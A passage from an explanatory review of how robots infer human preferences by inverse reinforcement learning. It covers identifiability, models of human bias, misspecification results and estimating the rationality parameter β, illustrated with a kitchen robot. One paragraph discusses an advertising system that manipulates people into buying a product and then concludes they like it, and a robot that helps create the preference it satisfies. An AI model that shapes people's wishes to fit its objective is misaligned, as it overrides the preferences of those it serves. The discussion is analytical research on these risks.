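People also judge one another's mistakes, and often agree. Almost everyone regards the influence of social security numbers on the prices people offer as an error rather than an expression of human values. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observation. Ten-month-old infants expect others to work harder for what they value more, which is consistent with this inference but doesn't show where the expectation comes from.

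People agree only up to a point about how to explain behaviour and which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known pair of gambles in which many people's choices violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A robot that used such judgements would have to decide whose to use, and whether to ask people before or after they heard the argument. These decisions would matter little in the case of the wrong cupboard, where nearly everyone would agree, but a great deal for loss aversion or an evening coffee.

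A designer could also point the robot to people's shared concepts without spelling them out. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that if an AI system already understands what human concepts mean, a simple reference to them might be enough. This is more practical now than when Armstrong and Mindermann wrote their paper, because language models learn from a great deal of text in which people call things mistakes. The experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that such models already interpret choices much as people do, errors included.

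### Would it help to look inside?

The premise that the observer sees only behaviour may not hold, because an observer might also study how the person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob's confident betting suggests that he has the only hand that could beat it. She calls his bet, perhaps because she wants money and is estimating her chances from the cards, or perhaps because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and is estimating her chances from his manner.

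The two versions of Alice run different programs. One estimates the probability of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. An observer who could read the program could tell which Alice she is, but only by knowing which variable stands for "probability of winning", and nothing in a brain has such a label. For a real person, it would also help to see how she acts in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that behaviour requires normative assumptions too.

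Even complete knowledge of how an agent works may not be enough to tell what it wants. Armstrong describes an agent programmed only to press button 0 until an outsider presses a button marked X, then press button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on. Perhaps it wants to press button 0 and X forces it to stop, or it wants to press button 1 and X allows it to. X might also change what it wants. Nothing in the program favours one of these readings over the others. The example is less worrying for people, because their brains contain much more evidence of what they want.

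### The easy problem and narrow tasks

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*, he imagines a program with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The program must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, even though it is much easier than the one a real robot faces.

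Christiano regards the model of human mistakes as the main part of the problem. If a robot only has to perform as well as an expert, it can copy her, and the more accurately it predicts her, the better. To do better than she does, it needs to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to drop, and that information comes entirely from the model of her mistakes. Ordinary training can't supply this model, because training rewards accurate prediction, and a perfect prediction reproduces her mistakes too.

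He also does not expect a principled answer from asking what the brain is optimising, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which people don't want a robot to pursue. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same objection to treating biases as strategies that suited our ancestors' environment.

Christiano also expected that ordinary progress in AI would make human behaviour fairly predictable without solving this problem. Centaur fits that expectation, since it predicts choices in many experiments and contains no reward function. Language models fit it less well, because they can identify what most people would call a mistake. He thought this was part of what was missing, but the models' answers are only as reliable as the human judgements behind them.

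He grants that goal inference works in narrow tasks, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. In his examples, it can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Armstrong and Mindermann also accept that existing methods perform well on many well-specified problems. The theorem still holds in the kitchen, but nearly everyone would accept the assumption there that she is usually better than chance at getting the drink she wants, and a robot that misjudges what she wants can find out when she complains.

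Experiments with known rewards also assume that people are pursuing those rewards. Reddy and colleagues could learn what players believed about a spacecraft's controls because they told the players where to land and assumed they were trying to land there. This is plausible in a game, but nobody can assign the goal in advance when a person chooses a career or medical treatment, and people may disagree about whether an unusual choice is a mistake.

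### Is there a reward function to find?

The discussion so far has relied on the premise that a person consists of a planner and a reward function. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* instead describes attributing preferences as a stance that an observer takes. It compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer treats something as having beliefs and goals in order to predict it. But here the observer attributes preferences in order to satisfy them, so good predictions can't show that the attribution was right.

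Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a reward function is the right thing to attribute to people. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a single number loses much of what guides a choice. People use thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. If the woman makes tea for a guest because it would be rude not to, a reward of +3 for tea leaves out the guest and the rudeness, so it gives no guidance about what to do when the guest brings her own drink.

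They also argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale. Suppose a woman can't decide between an evening with a friend and an evening of rest. If she valued the two equally, a small bonus, such as a free biscuit with the friend, would settle it. If she still can't decide, neither evening is better and they aren't equal. A reward function can't represent this because it must score one evening higher or score both the same. Adding noise doesn't solve this, because it treats her hesitation as an unreliable sign of a comparison she hasn't made.

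The strongest reply is that a robot often needs much less than a complete account of someone's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against one another, and fetching drinks is such a task. Where a single reward isn't enough, a designer can use several, or an incomplete ordering that leaves some options unranked against each other. These may describe the woman better, but the theorem still applies. A planner that ignores its input can fit any policy, whether that input is a reward function, an incomplete ordering or a list of reasons. Richer descriptions of what people value also give the robot more to infer.

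Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that Armstrong and Mindermann have identified a real difficulty. For models of human choice, they suggest resource rationality as a guide to which errors are plausible. For the robot's own conduct, they propose that the people affected negotiate and agree on standards that suit its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant. Such a standard could require the robot to follow the woman's considered plan for the evening, or to do what she asks at the cupboard. This is still a normative assumption, but people can examine and revise the agreement behind it. The robot would still need to infer which drink she means by "the usual".

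### Does a robot need to read minds?

In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) questions whether social understanding depends on inferring hidden mental states. He says most research on social robots assumes that meaning travels from a hidden state to visible behaviour, that understanding means inferring that state, and that behaviour and its context contain everything an onlooker needs.

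One of Jung's examples is a person in a hallway who raises a hand and moves it from side to side. On the usual view, you infer an intention to greet and then wave back. Drawing on sociologists who study conversation in detail, Jung argues that the movement is only a potential greeting, and that your response helps to make it one. He concludes that a robot should treat each action as a probe, see how the person takes it, and repair any misunderstanding.

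This is good advice in the kitchen. A robot that holds out a coffee cup and waits will learn more in two seconds than from a long analysis of how the woman walked. It doesn't need a theory of why she opened the near cupboard, and if it has misunderstood her, she can wave it away. People also coordinate in many everyday situations, such as passing in a doorway, without noticeably reasoning about one another's beliefs.

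Jung supports his case with conceptual arguments and existing systems, not a new experiment, and one of the systems fits his case poorly. He cites a 2016 paper by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues on autonomous cars that take account of how their own movements affect other drivers, and describes it as modelling social dynamics instead of internal states. The system combines participation with inference. The cars act on other drivers and respond to them, but they predict a driver's response by modelling her as maximising a reward function, which the researchers estimated by inverse reinforcement learning.

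Probing doesn't avoid the theorem either, because a person's reaction to a probe is more behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows how she would react to everything. Probing only reveals the useful parts of her policy sooner.

A robot can also coordinate smoothly with someone while being wrong about what they want. Suppose the robot hands the woman a coffee every evening, she takes it without hesitation, and she lies awake every night. The interaction itself succeeds, so the robot can see the problem only by considering what she wants beyond the moment. Jung credits theory of mind with major advances but objects to making it the foundation for all social interaction. Theory of mind seems better suited to questions such as whether to keep serving the coffee than to the handover itself.

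His account does raise a harder problem for inference. If she comes in with no settled wish and accepts coffee because the robot offers it, there was no earlier objective to recover, and the robot helped create the preference it then satisfied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe preferences as constructed. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a version in which an advertising system manipulates people into buying a product and concludes that they like it. They would count this as overriding people's preferences if it leads people to act badly by their own reward function. That test works only if the reward function stays fixed while behaviour changes. When a wish forms only during the exchange, a designer has to decide directly which kinds of influence are acceptable, and the person's later behaviour can't show whether the decision was right.

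## How a wrong model of the person distorts the inferred objective

A robot has to assume something about how people turn what they want into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody will ever build an error-free model of human behaviour, except perhaps for very narrow tasks. Misspecification is the mismatch between the assumed model and how the person actually chooses. Robots will improve as psychology does if a mostly accurate human model leads to a mostly accurate reward function, but they may not if a slight error can reverse the inferred objective. Researchers have found support for both possibilities, mostly because they count different things as errors and allow different reward functions.

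### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect of a wrong model by simulation. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of being in state s for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The maximum is over the actions a, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. A state's value is the value of the best action available there. A program can solve the equation by starting with any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side until the values stop changing.

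Chan and colleagues create a biased person by changing one part of the equation. Three of their eight changes are:

- A person with an illusion of control raises each transition probability to a power n and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With n = 2, she treats an 80% chance of success as 94%.
- An optimist multiplies each probability by exp(ω × the value of that outcome) before rescaling. With ω = 1, she treats an even chance of outcomes worth 1 and 0 as a 73% chance of the better one.
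- A short-sighted person applies the equation only h times, starting from values of zero, so rewards more than h steps away don't affect her choices.

The other changes include Boltzmann noise, loss aversion, hyperbolic discounting, and valuing an experience by its best moment instead of its total.

Chan and colleagues simulated people for two reasons. Real people have several biases at once, so a researcher can't recruit someone who has only one. A researcher also can't check an inferred reward without knowing the true one.

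Most of the simulations used 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had rewards, each with four possible levels, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The robot saw up to 30 actions and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Its score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. A robot that gave all 64 reward functions equal probability would score about 4.2.

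### When inference is worse than the prior

When the robot assumed noisy rationality with β = 10 and the person had a different bias, its log loss could be higher than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. Whether the robot used the wrong model mattered far more than which bias the person had.

A made-up example shows how a robot can end up worse off by watching someone. Suppose the woman in the kitchen values coffee 1 unit more than tea, but is so short-sighted that she considers only the near cupboard and takes tea. The robot starts with equal probabilities for "she prefers coffee by 1" and "she prefers tea by 1". With the correct model, it expects her to take tea in either case, so it stays at 50%. If it instead assumes she is noisily rational with β = 1, its probability that she prefers coffee falls to 27% after one choice and 2% after four. Its log loss rises from 0.69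 to 4.0 over those four choices, and keeps rising each time she takes tea again.

Chan and colleagues found the same kind of error in a grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards. Someone who plans at most four steps ahead goes for the nearer reward because she can't foresee reaching the farther one. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational infers that the nearer reward is almost as good as the farther one, or better.

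A log loss worse than the prior's means that the robot's confidence is misleading, which is a serious fault if the robot uses that confidence to decide whether to ask. The robot may still bring the right drink most of the time, because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The robot could avoid much of this loss by knowing only the type of bias. In many of the simulations, a robot that assumed the right bias with the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was also better than assuming noisy rationality. This held when the robot assumed steep discounting but the person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and in the reverse case. A designer who knows that people plan a certain task short-sightedly may therefore not need to measure exactly how far ahead they look.

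Shah and colleagues concluded that planning with a neural network made the inferred objective less accurate, and that this outweighed the benefit of learning the person's biases. Chan and colleagues instead gave the robot an exact model of the person, which made the inference much more accurate. Their result suggests that better methods of learning biases could still be worthwhile.

### Why a biased person can reveal more

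Chan and colleagues found that a robot with the right model of each person could learn more about the reward from 30 actions by a biased person than from a rational person's actions. This held for at least one strength of every bias they tested except loss aversion, or seven of the eight. They had expected a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from.

A rational person often does the same thing under many reward functions. In the ice grid, she makes a detour to a reward of 4 whether the smaller reward elsewhere is 1 or 0. Someone who plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0, so the robot can tell the two cases apart.

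The driving task shows the same effect. A simulated driver wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars while keeping up her speed. The four reward functions differ only in how much she cares about speed. She plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the robot knows which. The third column converts the log loss into the probability the robot typically gave the true reward function. The last column shows how closely a second algorithm's single estimate of the reward weights matched the true weights, where 1 means the proportions were exactly right.

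| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability of the true reward | Similarity of the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 |

A robot that learned nothing would give each of the four reward functions 25%. The driver who planned furthest ahead left the robot's estimates close to that, because she merged between the two cars however much she cared about speed. Drivers who planned less far ahead merged when they cared little about speed but went off the road to overtake when they cared a lot. The results in the last column call for some caution, because the researchers started the second algorithm's search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck.

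Noisy choices also show how much better one option is than another, which perfect choices don't. Chan and colleagues prove that this advantage can be arbitrarily large, but using it could take a lot of data. With β = 1, a noisily rational person picks the worse of two options about 5 times in 100,000 if the gap in value is 10 and about 2 times in 100,000 if it is 11, so telling these gaps apart would require observing a very large number of choices.

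The comparison with rational people also used each bias at its most informative strength, and many other strengths made inference worse. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a roughly correct model of the person is enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality, but that a robot needs a precise model to benefit from the person's biases. They suggest that people might be trained to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, and they call for studies with real users.

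### Do small errors in the model stay small?

Ignoring a bias altogether is a large modelling error. Hong and colleagues study how the error in the inferred reward changes as the robot's model gets closer to the person's behaviour. They measure the model's mismatch by the relative entropy between the real and assumed action probabilities, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

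With continuous actions, a tiny mismatch between the robot's model of a person and her actual behaviour can produce a squared error in the inferred reward parameter of more than half the largest possible value, even if the robot has seen her most likely actions. Suppose a person can open a tap to any setting from 0 to 1, and a reward parameter θ describes her preference, with values near 0 meaning she likes low settings and values near 1 meaning she likes high ones. The robot sees her open the tap fully and infers that θ is about 1. But θ may really be about 0 if she is also strongly drawn to a tiny range of settings around the one the robot saw, and the relative probabilities of her choosing any other settings match the model. Narrowing that range brings her behaviour as close to the model as one likes, while the robot's estimate of θ stays near 1.

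The positive result rules out such unlikely quirks by assuming strong log-concavity. Plot the log probability of an action against the reward parameter. The condition requires the curve to bend downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c, so it can have only one peak. Hong and colleagues then prove that

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch.

With unlimited data, the robot picks the parameters that give the person's actions the highest average log probability under its model. No model can score higher than the person's own action probabilities, so the robot's parameters can score higher than the true ones by at most the mismatch. The average log probability falls by at least c/2 times the squared distance from its peak, so the squared distance between the true parameters and the robot's is at most 2/c times the mismatch.

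The bound is more useful when c is larger. One example is a noisily rational choice between two drinks with β = 1, where the parameter is the difference in their value. The curve bends by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better drink. If the difference must lie between −3 and 3, c is 0.045, and the bound for a mismatch of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.67. If the difference can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, c is only 0.000045, and the bound for the same mismatch allows an error of up to 21. That is more than the distance between the two ends of the range, so the bound guarantees nothing.

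The condition fails when an action becomes less attractive as the parameter grows and then becomes attractive again. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is the best choice when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The curve has two peaks, and a small change in behaviour could move the robot's estimate from one to the other.

Hong and colleagues also show that the mismatch is at most proportional to the size of certain biases, such as a mistaken belief about the transition probabilities. But the constant of proportionality can be very large. It is 100,000 in their own grid worlds, which have five actions, rewards of up to 4 and γ = 0.98, so their experiments are a better guide to how large the errors are in practice. When they simulated people who underestimated randomness or discounted too steeply, small mismatches led to small errors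 in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues also used the game Lunar Lander, with data from ten people. The unknown reward parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A robot whose model assumed near-perfect flying could therefore misjudge where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then mixed it into the robot's model in increasing proportions. As the model became more human-like, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign that a small mismatch caused a large error.

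This is encouraging, but it is an easy test of gradual improvement. Mixing in the players' own policy moves the model straight towards their behaviour, whereas adding one bias to a model and leaving out another may not. The robot also had to infer only one number, and the test used the imitation policy in place of the players themselves.

### Errors that leave the best action unchanged

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study which errors in the human model are harmless. They treat the model as a function from reward functions to policies. The robot assumes the model f, but the person follows g. Given unlimited data, the robot finds a reward function that would produce the person's policy under f. The model f is robust to g if this inferred reward function is always equivalent to the true one, whatever the person wants. The definition also requires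 that inference with f recover an equivalent reward function when f is correct, and that the person never follow a policy that f rules out.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether reward functions are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one also requires them to rank all other policies in the same order.

A robot that assumes the person chooses perfectly has no tolerance for misspecification under either standard. It fails the stricter one even when the person does choose perfectly, because reward functions with the same best actions can rank the other policies differently. It fails the weaker one whenever the person departs from the best actions, because it takes whatever the person does in each state to be the best thing to do there and so infers a reward function with different optimal policies. If the woman always opens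 the near cupboard out of habit, the robot concludes that opening it is optimal.

Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action with nonzero probability and the best action most often, even if her choices don't follow the exponential formula. Suppose she chooses coffee 60% of the time, tea 30% and juice 10%. If coffee is her favourite, the robot will infer that correctly, whatever process produces the percentages.

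Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β. With β = 1, the robot infers from these percentages that coffee is worth 1.8 more than juice and tea 1.1 more. It therefore ranks always bringing tea above bringing coffee or juice at random, which averages 0.9 more than juice. But if she makes mistakes in some other way, coffee might be worth 10 more than juice and tea only 2 more, and bringing coffee or juice at random would be better.

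These results show that the Boltzmann model can handle unusual patterns of noise, but not a person whose most frequent action is not the best one, as sometimes happens with a systematic bias. That fits the poor results of noisy rationality in the simulations by Chan and colleagues. Maximum causal entropy, a related model that applies the maximum-entropy idea while accounting for uncertain outcomes, falls between the other two in robustness.

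### Large rewards that cancel out

A robot can also be wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny error in either can prevent the robot from guaranteeing the right optimal policies. In 2023 they expected that a tiny error would at least lead to a similar reward function, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that this isn't guaranteed.

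They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the order is reversed. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, for some reward functions the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true reward, a distance they consider very large.

Large rewards can cancel out under one discount factor but not under another. Suppose one reward function gives 0 for visiting the kitchen, and another gives 900 for entering it and −1,000 for leaving one step later. With γ = 0.90, a visit under the second function is worth 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so the two functions predict the same behaviour. With γ = 0.91, it is worth −10, which may outweigh everything else the person cares about. A robot that assumes the wrong one of these two discount factors may be unable to tell indifference to the kitchen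 from a strong dislike of it.

Errors in transition probabilities cause the same problem. In a model where an action's two outcomes are equally likely, rewards of 1,000 for one and −1,000 for the other average to 0. If the first outcome actually happens 51% of the time, the average is 20.

Skalse and Abate also consider small changes in behaviour of any kind. Suppose a woman takes coffee on 50.1% of days, and a slight error in the model or the data makes it look like 49.9%. The robot infers that she prefers tea, and the distance between the true and inferred reward functions is 1, the maximum. They prove that if the robot has to consider all reward functions, no human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee that the distance stays small after every such change.

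### How the results fit together

The three groups of researchers ask different questions, as the table shows.

| | Possible reward functions | What counts as an error | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | A short list | Low probability for the true reward | Average over simulated cases |
| Hong and colleagues | Only one fits the data best | Distance between reward parameters | Average over data sets, under log-concavity |
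| Skalse and Abate | All, unless the designer restricts them | Different ranking of policies | Guarantee for every reward function |

The results of Chan and colleagues are compatible with the bound. Ignoring a bias can produce a large mismatch, and the bound then allows a large error. Assuming the right bias with roughly the right strength usually reduces the mismatch and improves inference.

The other two conflict partly because they measure error differently. In the coffee example, with β = 1, the inferred difference in value changes from 0.004 to −0.004. Hong and colleagues would count this as a tiny error, while Skalse and Abate count it as the largest possible one. Which measure is better depends on why the woman's choices are so evenly divided. If she hardly cares which drink she gets, bringing her tea does almost no harm, but if she cares a great deal and chooses erratically, the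 robot will disappoint her every day. Skalse and Abate rightly object that the distance between parameters can't distinguish these cases, because multiplying a reward function by a positive constant changes the distance without changing the ranking.

The other difference is in which reward functions the robot considers. If two of them fit equally well, as in the kitchen with 900 and −1,000, the log probability is flat between them and c is zero. Hong and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, because they regard such ambiguity as a separate problem. The simulations by Chan and colleagues don't include reward functions with such large cancelling amounts either.

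The result of Hong and colleagues is probably the better guide for a robot that only has to learn how someone trades speed against comfort. Skalse and Abate's warning is more relevant to a robot that learns a separate reward, of any size, for every possible transition. They suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward function must still be among those allowed.

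A robot can behave badly in a new environment even when its inferred reward parameters are close to the true ones. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small differences between the true and inferred rewards, so they measure the error in the reward itself rather than how well a robot performs with it.

### Options the person never had

A robot can also have the right formula for how people choose but be wrong about which options they had. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan called this "choice set misspecification" and studied it in 2020. They used the framework of Jeon and colleagues, in which the designer has to list everything a person could have done.

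Suppose the woman carries a tray across a kitchen where someone has spilled water. She can take a route with two wet tiles or one with six, and she takes the one with two. The robot doesn't know about the six-tile route. It also thinks she could have taken a route with no wet tiles or a route with one, but a chair blocks both. It considers two equally likely reward functions, in which each wet tile is worth either −1 or 1 to her, and assumes β = 1.

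| Routes the robot thinks she could take | Probability that she dislikes wet tiles |
|---|---|
| 2 or 6 wet tiles (correct) | 98% |
| 0, 1 or 2 wet tiles | 12% |
| 0, 1, 2 or 6 wet tiles | 83% |

In the second row, her choice is the wettest route on the robot's list, so the robot concludes that she likes walking through water. Adding the six-tile route largely corrects the mistake, even though the list still includes two routes she couldn't take. A designer who isn't sure which options a person had should therefore be careful not to leave out bad ones the person may have rejected.

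Freedman and colleagues simulated similar mistakes on grids with lava, where the robot had to infer how much a person minded lava and long paths. Many errors in the robot's list of her available paths did little harm on average. If the best path was on both her list and the robot's, and the robot's list was too long or too short, the harmful cases were balanced by equally helpful ones. The worst results came when the best path was not available to her and the robot's list also omitted some of the paths that were. Her choice could then be the worst on the robot's list, and the robot sometimes inferred the opposite of what she wanted.

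### A better fit can mean a worse reward

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned in a 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that when a model predicts someone badly, making it flexible enough to fit her behavior may not improve the inferred reward. The robot can compare its predictions with what the person does, but it can't observe her reward function. If the human model is wrong, the reward that fits best may be one that makes up for the model's mistakes.

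Suppose the woman who plans on tea in the evening but gives in to coffee picks coffee on 3 days out of 10 when she chooses in the morning, and on 9 days out of 10 when she chooses at the cupboard. A simple model with one fixed preference and β = 1 fits the overall share of 60%, so the robot slightly favours coffee and has good reason to ask. A more flexible model, which lets the reward depend on when she chooses, fits both sets of choices exactly and raises the typical probability of her actual choices from 51% to 63%. But the robot now infers that coffee at the cupboard is worth 2.2 more to her than tea, and makes it for her every night. If she really wants tea, the robot serves her worse with the flexible model, even though that model predicts her choices better.

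Steinhardt and Evans were particularly concerned about long-term plans. A short recording may not show what someone is working towards, and small errors in the model can accumulate over a long series of actions. A robot that watches a student for a week might predict her well by assuming that she enjoys studying for its own sake. It would then encourage her to keep studying after she passed the exam she was preparing for.

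This warning is consistent with the bound that Hong and colleagues prove, which depends on the mismatch between the person's behaviour and what the model predicts for her true reward function. A robot can't measure that mismatch directly without already knowing her true reward function. In practice, it measures fit using whichever reward function makes the model's predictions best match her behaviour, and this fit can improve while the mismatch gets worse.

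## Acting when the model of the person is in doubt

A robot has to decide what to do even though no model of a person is certain. The simplest precaution is to measure how reliably the person chooses instead of assuming it.

### Measuring β

Researchers often set the rationality parameter β to 1 or another fixed value for every person and task. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) instead gave people a known reward to pursue, recorded their choices and found the β that made those choices most probable. For example, if the right cupboard is worth 2 more than the wrong one and someone opens the right one on 73 mornings out of 100, β is about 0.5. The robot then uses this value to infer rewards it doesn't know.

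In the simulations, simulated people moved through small grids of coloured squares, and the robot had to infer how much they valued each colour. It fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback on known rewards, then inferred each unknown reward from five more. When the simulated people chose very noisily, a robot with a fitted β lost much less reward than one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

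People make mistakes, and when someone chooses wrongly, the probability of that choice under their true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. With β = 3, a single wrong choice of cupboard put the robot's odds at about 400 to 1 in favour of the wrong drink. With β = 0, the robot learns nothing and keeps its prior.

Ghosal and colleagues also claim that if a person never errs, their true reward fits at least as well as any other, whatever β the robot assumes. In their proof, they overlook that rewards can differ in how strongly they favour the same choice. With β = 1, a reward that favours coffee over the alternative by 3 gives coffee a probability of 95%, and one that favours it by 2 gives 88%, so the larger reward fits better even if the smaller is true. The robot brings coffee under either reward, so with a person who never errs, a low β mostly slows the robot's learning.

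People with systematic biases don't follow the Boltzmann formula at any β, but a fitted β may still help. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who judged an experience largely by its best moment, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about the results of their actions. When the robot learned from demonstrations, fitting β improved the inferred rewards for all but the optimists and pessimists. Even where fitting β helped, a robot given the exact bias often did much better.

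The β that best fitted a short-sighted person was nearly the same for every reward, so a value measured on known rewards also suited unknown ones. For optimists, the best β varied more with the reward. But a stable β isn't enough to identify a person's reward. When simulated people valued each step only a tenth as much as the one before, the formula fitted their behavior well, but about equally well under every reward, so the robot couldn't tell which reward was theirs.

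Seven people then took part in a study on the same kind of grid. For each of five rewards, they answered five comparisons and gave five demonstrations, using controls that sometimes slipped. The robot inferred each reward with a β fitted to the other four. This worked better than β = 1 for the demonstrations and no worse for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request. The sample was small, and the experimenters had told the participants what to want, as in Reddy and colleagues' study.

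How reliable a person is also affects which kind of feedback the robot should request. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations narrow down the reward fastest at first, but their simulated people never made mistakes. With noisy people, Ghosal and colleagues found comparisons more informative, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A noisy demonstrator may end up in places that reveal nothing about the reward, whereas for a comparison the robot can pick two paths that differ in a useful way. Underestimating β can therefore do harm too. A robot that assumes β = 1 when people answer comparisons with β = 10 may ask for demonstrations when comparisons would help more.

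### When a wrong β only changes the scale

A wrong β can also be almost harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a soft-optimal person, who chooses noisily and plans knowing that later choices will be noisy too. Because only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour, a robot that assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2 infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, but the ranking of paths by total reward stays the same.

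Villin and colleagues still find an error because their robot also acts noisily, and the amount of noise depends on the size of the rewards. The error is at most proportional to the square of the relative mismatch between the true β and the assumed one. This square is 0.01 if the true β is 10% above the assumed one, and 1 if it is twice the assumed one. More demonstrations don't remove the error, and the guarantee applies only if the mismatch is small enough.

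This doesn't contradict the simulations on coloured grids, because rescaling can make up for a wrong β only under certain conditions. The robot's candidate rewards must include ones of the right size, it must have enough data to find the best fit, and one β must describe everything the person does. On the coloured grids, the robot had only 1,000 candidate rewards and five pieces of feedback, so overconfidence could do lasting damage. A single rescaling also can't correct a β that is too high for demonstrations and too low for comparisons.

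Even within one type of feedback, people may choose more carefully with knives than with cupboards. Lerner's model allows for this by letting β vary from state to state, but this makes the reward harder to infer. For example, someone who takes tea and coffee equally often may have no preference, or may be choosing almost at random at that cupboard (β close to 0).

### A low β as a warning

A low β can also mean that the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the robot is again carrying a mug past a row of glasses, and the woman pushes its arm towards them because there is a hot kettle on the other side. The model doesn't include kettles. Its only two explanations are that she cares about clearance from the glasses or about a direct path, and neither fits the push well. With β fixed at 3, the robot gives the direct path a probability of 95%, because that explanation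 fits better than the other.

In 2020, Andreea Bobu, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed that a robot should infer β together with the reward:

P(R, β | D) is proportional to P(D | R, β) × P(R) × P(β).

Suppose the robot starts by giving β = 0 and β = 3 equal probability. After the push towards the glasses, it gives β = 0 a probability of 93% and the direct path only 53%, so it has learned very little about what she wants. If she had pushed the arm away from the glasses, which fits the robot's model, it would have given clearance a probability of 77%. A robot with β fixed at 3 would have given it 95%, so allowing for β = 0 also slows learning from sensible corrections.

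For corrections to a moving arm, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues used a quicker estimate. The robot compares how hard the person pushed with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder, they probably wanted something else, so the robot lowers β and adjusts its objective less. The researchers tested this on an arm with seven joints, using demonstrations and physical corrections. When people cared about something outside the robot's list of features, the estimated β fell, and the robot drew fewer wrong conclusions than one that fully trusted every correction. The robot still learned from people when the list covered what they cared about.

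From a low β, the robot can't tell what its model is missing, or whether the person was just clumsy. If it only discounts the push, it will carry the next mug past the kettle in the same way. A high β doesn't guarantee that the robot's explanation is correct, so the method can't detect behaviour that the robot explains wrongly. If the kettle stood beside the glasses, a push away from both would look like a sensible attempt to keep the mug away from the glasses. The woman who gives in to coffee every evening would also seem highly rational to a robot that thinks she wants coffee.

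Jaime Fisac, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues had used the same idea in 2018 to predict where pedestrians will walk. Suppose a step straight ahead is worth 1 more to a pedestrian than a step to either side, and a drone starts by giving β = 0 and β = 3 equal probability. It predicts a 62% chance of a step ahead. If the pedestrian steps aside, perhaps to avoid a puddle the drone doesn't know about, the predicted chance that the next step is ahead falls to 40%. The drone then has to keep clear of a larger area until the pedestrian becomes predictable again.

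Fisac and colleagues combined such predictions with limits on how far a drone can stray from its planned path to estimate the risk of a collision. They demonstrated the system with a quadcopter flying around a walking person. A drone can usually keep its distance when its predictions are in doubt, but a robot that is supposed to bring someone a drink has no such safe default.

### Keeping every reward that fits

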